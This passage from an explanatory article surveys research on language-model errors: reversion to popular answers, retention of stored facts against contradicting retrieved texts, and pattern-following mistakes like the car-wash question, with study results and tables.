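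In Movies, the typical wrong answer was much less popular than the right one, so a common name replacing a rare one can't explain most of these errors. In Basketball, the model repeatedly named the same well-known cities. Some of the repetition arises because there are fewer cities than film directors, and a big city is a sensible guess for an unfamiliar player. Still, Basketball was the only one of the three datasets to produce a default that a user could learn to recognise, and it was also where the models knew least. This fits the idea that reversion marks missing knowledge, although the datasets also differed in the type of answer.

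Wrong answers often came with high confidence, which Ni and colleagues measured as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence on birthplaces averaged 79%, more than twice its accuracy. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence was higher when more documents mentioned the answer together with the subject. After allowing for the separate popularity of the subject and the answer, the correlations ran from 0.14 to 0.66, and they did not weaken as the Qwen2.5 models got larger. Confidence was less consistently related to the popularity of the answer itself, with correlations from −0.11 to 0.31.

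For birthplaces, the link between confidence and shared documents disappeared. The researchers suggest that there was too little variation to measure, since few documents mention a player together with a city and nearly all the wrong answers were popular cities. Document counts therefore did not predict confidence for the errors that leaned most toward popular answers. The results are correlations, and Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the models' training text.

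Ni and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate the probability that an answer was right from the model's confidence and the popularity figures. The expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and the average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Popularity contributed little to the better calibration, since the same network reached a calibration error of 0.052 with confidence as its only input. The models were overconfident in general, so almost any correction trained on their right and wrong answers would have helped.

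Popularity improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Adding the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. Used alone, this number separated right answers from wrong ones with 88% accuracy for films and 87% for songs, but only 62% for birthplaces. The answer's fame was 61–68% accurate on the three datasets. A famous answer is therefore weak grounds for suspicion. There are stronger grounds when hardly any documents connect the answer with the subject, but a user can't see this from the model's output.

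### Right answers from the wrong source

A common answer can also be right, and then the output doesn't show whether the model had stored the fact. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, distinguished between these two causes in three older models, GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2.

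They first asked each question in several phrasings. If an answer did not recur, they classed it as guesswork. They classed a recurring answer as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, if the model could not have stored the fact and the prompt contained a suitable clue. They classed it as exact recall if it was correct, the subject was well known enough for the model to have stored the fact, and the prompt contained no such clue.

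To collect heuristics, the researchers asked models about invented people. No training text could have contained facts about these people, but the models still gave answers that stayed the same when the prompt was reworded. GPT-2 XL did so for almost 1,900 invented facts. Some answers reflected the name, such as South Korean citizenship for someone with a Korean-sounding name. Others reflected the phrasing, since "was born in" can lead to "London" whoever the subject is. A model can therefore give the same answer across rewordings even when it has no data about the subject.

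Saynova and colleagues also re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They judged that 510 of them probably relied on heuristics. In another count, 365 had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. These counts are estimates, because the filters detect only the possibility of a heuristic, but they show why accuracy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. A default based on a name will be right for most people with that kind of name and wrong for the exceptions, even though the model may have equally little data on both.

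The difference is partly visible inside the models. The researchers disrupted a model's internal processing of the subject's name, restored it one layer at a time, and measured how far each layer brought back the original answer. A small classifier used these measurements to distinguish between exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text continuation with 72–78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. A user with only a chat window can't make these measurements.

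### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

It is hard to tell from a model's ordinary errors whether it chose a wrong answer because that answer was popular. To test this, Abdallah and colleagues kept each question and its right answer the same and varied the popularity of the wrong options. They took 12,210 questions from four datasets, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and chose from these by Wikipedia page views. They tested 22 open models on all four datasets and several commercial models on 874 of the questions, which require combining more than one fact.

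| Wrong options | 22 open models, average accuracy | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

If popular wrong options drew models away from the right answer, accuracy should be lowest in the second row. This is true for the two commercial models, which scored 6 to 7 points lower than with random options. The drop was about as large for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, but the average for the open models hardly changed. The researchers suggest that a very famous wrong option can be easy to rule out because it has little to do with the question, which could hide a real tendency to choose popular answers. With one very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones, the open models' accuracy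 fell slightly, to 40.1%.

The paper's stronger claims depend on figures that its design largely guarantees. In one test, 99.8% of errors went to an option more popular than the right one, but every wrong option in that test was more popular. The paper also reports that, of the questions the open models missed in the second row, they answered 29% correctly when the wrong options were unpopular. Averaged over the four datasets, models got 16.4% of questions wrong with popular wrong options and right with unpopular ones, but the overall accuracies imply that the reverse was true for about 16.9%. Such changes may only mean that the models were unsure.

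A cleaner comparison comes from questions where the right answer was "none of the above" and the wrong ones were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time, "none of the above" 11% of the time, and the two obscure names the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. Fame had only a modest effect here, and the models' failure to reject all the names was a bigger problem.

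Abdallah and colleagues also used the prompt to instruct models to choose by factual accuracy and warn them that "popular options may be incorrect distractors". When the wrong options were popular, this warning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 45.5% to 48.3% and that of Gemma 2 9B from 33.6% to 35.2%. Phi-4 stayed at about 53%, and Qwen2.5 7B fell from 42.0% to 37.8%. A correction that lowers the probability of popular options worked far better, raising the average accuracy of the 22 models to 75.8%. In this test, however, the correct option is always the least popular, so penalising popularity favours it by design. With random wrong options, the correction raised accuracy by 7 points.

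### Unlikely answers to solvable tasks

Substitution can occur even when the prompt contains everything the model needs to work out the answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this by asking GPT-4 to decode sentences in which each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the sentence means, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences correctly when the correct answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

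To see what replaced the unlikely answers, the researchers took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one. When the models decoded the sentences from a cipher, "a bridge of their owl" became "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with "otters" became one to collaborate with "others". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likely word more often than the correct one.

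The substitutions became more extreme when the cipher itself was rare. A shift of 13 places is the most common in web text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 often produced a well-known saying instead of the message, and once produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Its output was on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with 3 for a shift of 13. McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian explanation is that the less a model has learned about how the input determines the output, the more its answer depends on the prior.

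Of the results on substitution, this one best supports treating reversion as a warning. Reversion was strongest where the model had the least practice and was least accurate. A user could also notice it without knowing the right answer, because few people encrypt lines from Hamlet. However, the signal concerns a skill, and a poorly learned cipher is weak evidence about whether the model knows facts about other subjects.

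Accuracy was also higher on the more common version of other tasks. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but 32% of the time in reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. When it sorted numbers, where ascending and descending order are both common, it was correct 82% and 80% of the time, respectively.

Reasoning models have reduced these failures. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to work through problems before answering. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The accuracy gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reappeared on harder versions, such as sorting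 words that all begin with the letter "i".

Even when its accuracy was nearly the same on both tasks, o1 sometimes needed more reasoning for the rare one. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens on the second task. The task's rarity increased the amount of reasoning but caused almost no wrong answers, so there was almost no reversion to observe.

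## Keeping a known fact when a text contradicts it

Retention, unlike substitution, involves a stored answer, which the model repeats even though a text in the prompt contradicts it. Researchers call this contradiction a knowledge conflict. Many chatbots now search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. They do this partly to correct outdated or mistaken facts in the weights, which cannot work if the model ignores the documents.

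Because models store best the facts that their training text repeats often, retention may be a sign of plentiful data instead of scarce data.

### The knowledge-conflict experiment

The standard experiment has three steps. A researcher asks a question with no supporting text and records the answer, then finds or writes a text that supports a different answer, and finally asks the question again with that text in the prompt. Many studies summarise the results with the memorization ratio:

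M = (original answers) / (original answers + answers that match the text).

If a model repeats its original answer in 20 of 100 trials, gives the text's answer in 60 and gives another answer in the remaining 20, M is 0.25. The model's resistance is 0.20, because resistance is calculated over all 100 trials.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created contradicting texts by replacing a name throughout a passage. In one altered passage, the United States entered the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. They fine-tuned models from the T5 family of language models to answer questions from a passage, then tested them on the altered passages, counting only questions that a model answered correctly from the original passage. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, kept the original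 answer in up to 20% of cases, compared with up to 75% for one fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories.

Two of their results link retention to familiarity. The models kept the original answer most often on questions that were in their fine-tuning data or similar to it, and the memorization ratio rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The models' confidence did not reliably identify these cases. On questions from the Natural Questions training set, confidence fell after the substitution in 87% of the cases where the model switched to a third answer, but in only 63% of those where it kept the original.

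Later work found much less retention. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained on many passages at a time instead of one, and found a memorization ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the altered passages were the problem. Replacing a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. In one of their examples, "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", everything except "London" still points to Washington. They therefore asked eight models for answers with supporting background, and had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting a different answer. A separate classifier checked that each passage supported its answer. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since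 its first answer was not firm.

The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, tended to keep their stored answers when given the altered passages. But they readily adopted the false answer when a coherent passage supporting it was the only evidence. When the prompt contained one passage supporting each answer, they mostly returned to their original answer, a tendency Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias.

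These results largely explain why one group found that models kept the known fact and the other found that they accepted the text's version, although the two groups also tested different models. The results also mean that a model's resistance can change greatly with how the contradicting text is written, which is unrelated to how much the model learned about the subject.

### Susceptibility and familiar names

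To compare subjects, one has to hold the texts constant. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, did this with a score for how far texts in general can move a model's answer to a given question. Let p(a | q) be the probability of answer a to question q without a text, and p(a | c, q) its probability with text c in the prompt. The persuasion score of the text adds up the change over all possible answers:

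ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)].

It is zero if the text changes nothing, and it grows as the text moves the probabilities further. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many texts:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q).

Suppose two texts are equally likely, one giving French as a country's official language and the other German. For an invented country, a model might give French a probability of 0.5 without a text, 0.9 after the French text and 0.1 after the German one. With natural logarithms, the susceptibility is 0.37. If the model has learned in training that a country's official language is French, the three probabilities might be 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, and the susceptibility is only 0.01.

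Du and colleagues tested 122 types of relationship, with 50 real and 50 invented names for each. They used Pythia, a family of open models with a public training corpus. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real names than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 relationships with open questions, and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size and did not appear in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

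They also counted how often each name appeared within 50 words of its answer in the training corpus. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23. It is weak partly because names that often appeared near their answers had low susceptibility scores, while the scores of names that rarely did ranged from low to high. If a text easily changes an answer, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the subject is unfamiliar, but an answer that doesn't change may concern either a familiar or an unfamiliar subject.

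### Right and wrong answers in ClashEval

Models can be wrong about familiar subjects, so it matters whether they keep right answers more often than wrong ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this on 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the right answer and with altered versions containing wrong ones. The table covers cases where either the model's closed-book answer or the document was right, but not both.

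| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong document | Kept a wrong answer against a right document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 4.1% |

When a text contradicted their answers, all six models, which newer ones have since replaced, kept right answers several times as often as wrong ones. If the model were right in half of these conflicts and the text in the other half, an answer that the model kept would be right 93% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for Llama 3.

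The documents partly explain this. The wrong ones included doses ten times the correct amount and joke names such as "Miameme" for Miami, which a model can reject as implausible without knowing the answer. The correct documents had no such errors planted in them. The further a document's value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it.

The models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. The rate fell by about 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the closed-book answer's probability, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this confidence to correct the final answers. They ranked each model's answers by probability, separately for those given with and without a document, and restored the closed-book answer wherever it ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to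 75.4%. Restoring closed-book answers at random would have given 57.5%, with the same number of errors from ignoring a correct document. Greater confidence in a closed-book answer was therefore a reason to trust it, as well as to expect the model to keep it.

### Five recent models under different prompts

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran the experiment on five newer models, three commercial (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). The 450 questions came from PopQA and were split into three groups of 150 by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. Rare subjects had at most 373 views, mid-range ones 379 to 2,864, and popular ones at least 2,893. Each opposing text was one confident sentence giving a randomly chosen answer of the same kind as the correct one, such as another director's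 name for a question about who directed a film.

The prompts differed in how they brought the model's own knowledge into play:

- With the text alone, the prompt consisted of the sentence and the question.
- With a reminder, the prompt also told the model what it had answered earlier.
- With its own answer in the conversation, the model's earlier reply appeared as its own turn, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed.
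- With explicit instructions, which Jeripity Venkata tried on 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

The next table shows how often the models did not follow the opposing sentence, including answers that matched neither the sentence nor the earlier reply. Such answers were a small share for most models when their own answer was in the conversation, but about a quarter for DeepSeek.

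| Model | Text alone: rare | Text alone: popular | Own answer in conversation: rare | Own answer in conversation: popular | Told to use own knowledge: rare | Told to use own knowledge: popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 28.3% | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 29.0% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
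| DeepSeek V3 | 2.7% | 6.0% | 35.6% | 56.6% | 23.5% | 60.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.3% | 28.0% | 15.4% | 46.2% | 44.1% | 72.7% |

Given only the text, all the models except Llama followed the contradicting sentence almost every time, however well known the subject. Popularity made a large difference once the conversation included the model's own answer. In a regression on page views, the odds of following the sentence fell by 31–40% each time views rose by a factor of about 2.7. This effect was robust for four of the models but not for Gemini, whose resistance hardly varied with popularity.

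GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98% of the time after a reminder and 84% after an actual earlier reply of its own. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the commercial models treat a reminder as more information from the user rather than as their own commitment.

Explicit instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, the models gave its answer nearly every time. If a model is instructed to use its own knowledge, keeping its stored answer does not count as reversion, because the model is following the instruction. The models followed that instruction more reliably on popular subjects than on rare ones.

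Jeripity Venkata theorizes that a different factor dominates in each situation. When there is only a text, its quality matters most. When the model's own answer is also involved, the most important factor is how strongly the model has stored the fact. When there is an instruction about sources, the instruction matters most. The experiments support most of this, but they never varied the quality of the text, so that part of the theory relies on comparing the results of Longpre and colleagues with those of Xie and colleagues.

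Random choice also produced some absurd sentences, including one that made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American senator Rand Paul. To check whether such sentences affected the results, Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the text alone. Llama's difference between rare and popular subjects shrank but did not disappear.

### What a kept answer indicates

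These figures make it possible to reason backwards from a kept answer to the kind of subject it concerns. With its own answer in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to follow the sentence on 4.7% of rare subjects, 12.0% of middling ones and 28.3% of popular ones. If we treat all of these as kept answers and assume that the three groups are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(popular | kept) = 0.283 / (0.047 + 0.120 + 0.283) = 0.63.

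The same calculation gives 0.27 for a moderately common subject and 0.10 for a rare one, each down from 0.33 before the test. A user who concluded from the kept answer that the subject was rare would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The groups may not be equally common. Someone who works in a specialised field might ask about rare subjects 80% of the time and about each of the other groups 10% of the time. If the model keeps its answer, the probability that the question concerns a rare subject falls from 80% to 48%, though this is still the most likely group.

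Popularity is only a stand-in for accuracy, and Jeripity Venkata also compared right and wrong answers directly, using the version with a reminder. The prediction was that models would defend their wrong answers more stubbornly, out of overconfidence. Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite. Without any text, it had answered 221 of the 450 questions correctly, or 49%. It failed to follow the sentence on 43.4% of these and on 17.0% of the 229 it had got wrong. The probability that a kept answer was right is therefore

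P(right | kept) = (221 × 0.434) / (221 × 0.434 + 229 × 0.170) = 0.71.

Where Llama gave in to the sentence, its original answer had been right only 40% of the time.

Llama's resistance has an AUROC of 0.37 as a warning of wrong answers, with one trial per question and ties counting as half. This is worse than guessing because resistance tends to accompany correct answers. As a sign of correct answers, it would have an AUROC of 0.63, which is still below most existing confidence signals.

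The other four models showed no significant difference between right and wrong answers, with AUROCs, calculated in the same way, between 0.48 and 0.50. The test had little chance of finding a difference for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, because they almost always follow the sentence after a mere reminder. GPT-5.5 resisted the sentence in only about 8 of its 450 answers. A comparison with the models' own replies in the conversation would be more informative, since Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted much more often there.

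### Facts that change or are in dispute

In the findings so far, models resisted a contradicting text more when the fact was more familiar. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this pattern. It found that facts that change over the years, or that people disagree about, were harder to update than stable ones. The paper argues that a model may have met such a fact many times in conflicting versions, so one might have expected it to be easier to update, since the model had no single answer to learn.

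The dataset has 2,500 static facts, 2,495 "temporal" facts with more than one edit in Wikidata, and 694 disputable facts from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects. In the table, "kept" means a model gave the same answer with and without a text that supported a different answer, and "adopted" means it switched to the text's answer.

| Model | Kept: static | Kept: temporal | Kept: disputable | Adopted: static | Adopted: temporal | Adopted: disputable |
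|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 78.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 70.5% | 51.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.9% | 7.5% | 7.4% | 61.5% | 44.8% | 59.5% |

Retention rose for every model, but by only 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Adoption fell much more, by 17 to 19 points for temporal facts. Most of that fall must come from cases where the model gave neither its original answer nor the text's. Conflicting data may therefore disrupt a model's reading of a text more than they make it likely to keep any one answer.

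Marjanović and colleagues also looked for what predicts how far a text moves Llama 2's answers to the temporal questions. The number of edits to a fact had a correlation of −0.27 with the size of the shift, so answers about frequently edited facts moved less. The subject's popularity had a weak correlation of 0.10, so answers about popular subjects moved slightly more, if anything. Augenstein, one of the researchers, treats how changeable a fact is as a better predictor than popularity.

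Jeripity Venkata found the reverse in the five newer models, where page views predicted resistance and Wikidata edits added no predictive power. However, Marjanović and colleagues counted changes to the particular fact, such as a film's director, whereas Jeripity Venkata counted all changes to the subject's entry. PopQA also consists mostly of facts that do not change, such as who wrote a book, so many edits to an entry are weak evidence that the training text contains conflicting versions of the fact.

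Edit counts are a doubtful measure of whether a fact changes. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts in DynamicQA had only two edits. Such edits can easily be corrections or changes of spelling, and many of the questions ask about things that don't change, like a film's director.

Dey and colleagues compared DynamicQA with MuLan, a dataset that had led to the opposite conclusion, that changing facts are easier to update. MuLan selects changing facts by the type of relationship, so that the answer can differ from year to year. Dey and colleagues reproduced both results, then applied each study's method to the other's data. Changing facts in MuLan were easier to update by either method. Those in DynamicQA were harder to update for all the models by DynamicQA's method, and for three of four models by MuLan's. The disagreement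 therefore seems to come mainly from how each dataset defines a changing fact.

MuLan's finding also varied with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, it held clearly only for the version with 4 billion parameters. In the versions with 1 and 12 billion, the update rates for changing and unchanging facts differed by less than one percentage point. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether a text reliably corrects facts that have changed.

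Differences in the models' confidence may explain why the two results conflict. In MuLan, the models were less confident about changing facts than about unchanging ones, and the changing facts were easier to update. In DynamicQA, they were slightly more confident about the temporal facts, which were mostly harder to update. Both results would follow if the ease of updating a fact depended more on the model's confidence in its answer than on whether the fact had changed. Nobody has tested this directly, and the confidence differences in DynamicQA are only 1 to 4 percentage points.

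If inconsistent training data do make a model more resistant to text that contradicts what it learned, that would partly support treating reversion as a warning, because the model may well be wrong about a fact that has changed. But the problem would then be conflicting data rather than scarce data, and more text of the same kind would not necessarily solve it.

### Real documents

Most of these experiments try to change a model's answer with a false text. The documents a chatbot retrieves in ordinary use are more often correct. Augenstein reports that retrieved documents rarely conflict with a model's stored knowledge, and that tests with artificial texts exaggerate how often models reject the text they are given.

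In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual set-up. They took questions a model had answered wrongly without a text and gave it a genuine passage containing the right answer. On six sets of questions, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Llama and Mixtral switched to the right answer about 77% of the time on average, and to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time.

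The study included only wrong answers, so every answer the models kept was wrong. But the models kept so few wrong answers that a user who relied on retention to find errors would have missed at least 94% of them. The user would also have needed a document with the right answer to run the test.

Wrong stored answers were more likely to persist when they also appeared in the passage. For example, one question asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. The model's stored answer was Beyoncé, and the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong stored answer appeared in the passage in 32–88% of the cases where the model kept it, depending on the question set, compared with 5–28% of all cases.

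To test whether this was a cause, Kortukov and colleagues added the wrong answer to the prompt after the words "Unrelated text". The rate at which Llama kept its wrong answer rose from 1.4% to 12.5% on Natural Questions, and from 0.4% to 12.0% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Removing the wrong answer from passages that contained it lowered the rate by less than two percentage points, partly because the rate was already low. Llama still kept some wrong answers after the removal, which the researchers attributed partly to poor reading.

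This may also help explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues found, since a prompt with passages for both sides always contains the model's stored answer. Resistance again depended on the prompt's wording. A single stray name could raise it up to thirtyfold without changing what the model knew.

### Retention and the four-step argument

Most of the evidence from tests with contradicting texts goes against the argument's first premise, that models revert where training data are scarce. The texts swayed Pythia more easily on invented names than on real ones, and swayed at least four of the five recent models more easily on rare subjects than on popular ones. This matches the prediction from the Bayesian example of the shops.

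In the earlier illustration of 1,000 questions, the model is 40% accurate on the 200 where data are scarce and 90% accurate on the 800 where they are plentiful. If it kept its answer at the rates Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed with its own reply in the conversation (4.7% on rare subjects and 28.3% on popular ones), it would be right on 88% of the questions where it kept its answer and 78% of those where it did not. A user who discarded the kept answers would be discarding the more accurate ones.

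Using the test in reverse, by distrusting answers that the model gives up, has a better basis but is not very practical. With the text alone, Claude gave way on at least 98% of questions in every group, so a user learns almost nothing from seeing it give way. Irrelevant text can also displace a known answer. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment with six models in which an unrelated passage did so in more than 60% of cases. Resistance to a contradicting text can reflect what a model knows only if the wording of the text, the model's earlier replies and any instructions about sources stay the same from one question to the next, which they seldom do in an ordinary conversation.

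## Following a familiar pattern against an understood instruction

In retention, a model keeps a fact it knows well, and its answer is often right. In pattern-following, the model also knows enough to answer correctly, but it gets the answer wrong because it applies a familiar method to a problem that the prompt has changed. Unlike a model that lacks the knowledge, it can state the relevant fact or rule when asked for it alone.

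The best-known example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions of this type. It attributes the errors to models failing to apply their knowledge that a car has to be present for a wash or a repair.

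### How frequency could favour the wrong answer

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain such errors by how often competing patterns occur in training text. In their account, a prompt contains cues, and each cue calls up a way of handling the question. Here "50 metres" calls up choosing transport by distance, which leads to "walk", and "car wash" calls up checking what the errand requires, which leads to "drive". Each pattern has a prior weight π, which is the cue's share of the training text multiplied by how often that cue goes with that way of handling it. The odds of the wrong answer are then roughly

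P(walk) / P(drive) ≈ (π_distance / π_errand) × (a_distance / a_errand),

where a is the probability that a pattern, once in use, produces its answer.

Suppose that training text mentions short distances four times as often as car washes, that half the passages about short distances concern whether to walk, and that a tenth of those about car washes concern getting the car there. The prior weight of the walking pattern is then 4 × 0.5/0.1 = 20 times that of the car-wash pattern. If both patterns produce their answers equally reliably, the probability of "walk" is 20/21, or about 95%.

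The formula needs three assumptions:

- Only these two cues and the two ways of handling them matter.
- The rest of the prompt does not make one pattern more plausible relative to the other.
- Each pattern almost never produces the other's answer, and the distance pattern is at least as reliable as the errand pattern.

The result depends mostly on the second assumption, because if nothing in the prompt can favour the right pattern, the model will prefer the more frequent one almost by definition. Hu and colleagues therefore add a version in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each pattern by up to a factor B. The prompt can then favour the errand by at most B², so the model prefers the wrong answer whenever the prior ratio exceeds B². With a ratio of 20, the model prefers "walk" if B is 3, since 20 is more than 9, but it may prefer "drive" if B is 5.

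They also allow for an exception when two cues have often appeared together in training, because the model may have learned which of them matters. This may since have happened with the car-wash question, because later training text probably includes discussions of it.

As in the law of knowledge overshadowing, the error depends on a ratio of frequencies, not on the amount of training text. Hu and colleagues could not measure these frequencies because they had no access to the training text of the models they tested, so the argument remains a possible explanation.

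### How much the errand counts

Li and colleagues measured how much weight models give to the errand. They asked seven open models the car-wash question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where distance is a sensible guide. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would have a negative s at every distance, with no change as the distance grew.

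None of the seven models did this. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both errands, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash only lowered s by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. At 100 metres, this was too little to change the answer to "drive" for six of the seven models, which switched somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

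In Bayesian terms, the models combine the errand with their prior as just one more piece of evidence, when it should determine the answer. Lowering s by 2.0 multiplies the odds of driving by about 7, and lowering it by 10.1 multiplies them by about 24,000. The prompt therefore changes the relative plausibility of the two patterns, contrary to the simple formula's second assumption. The version with a limited effect is closer to what Li and colleagues observed.

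The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive", but its preference also varied with distance. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly preferred walking (s = 0.9). The car wash lowered s by about 2.5, which was enough to give the right answer.

### When the right answer is also a default

This is a problem for tests that count right answers, since a model may say "drive" only because that is its usual advice. Li and colleagues met the problem in their own Heuristic Override Benchmark, which has 500 prompts in which a tempting cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. On the 142 basic questions where the requirement applied, 14 models averaged 84.2%. They did worst, at 61.5%, when the requirement was that something be present, like the car. In 19 scenarios with several versions, weakening the tempting cue raised accuracy from 70.0% to 84.3%. The benchmark also has versions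 without the requirement, but these usually differ in other ways too, so comparing them can't establish why an answer was right.

The researchers then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. In each pair, a small edit removes the requirement and reverses the right answer. For example, changing a couch to a lamp makes the object light enough to carry, and someone going to the car wash for a gift card can walk. Human raters agreed on the right answers before any model saw the questions. The table shows how often some of the ten models acted as though the requirement applied.

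| Model (July 2026 versions) | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The first column should be high and the second low. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that was no longer there. A user who checked only for missed requirements would not catch this error.

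The models again had the most difficulty with requirements that something be present. Pooled over the ten models, 73% of choices were correct, compared with 92–100% for the other types. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Prompts that encourage more careful reasoning helped little. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt clearly improved a model's ability to tell the two versions apart, and the gain was small.

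Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions with two options each, such as whether to tow a trailer to an inspector who has to test its brakes. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2. As in the first column of the table, a model could do well through caution alone, because every question contains a requirement that rules out the tempting option.

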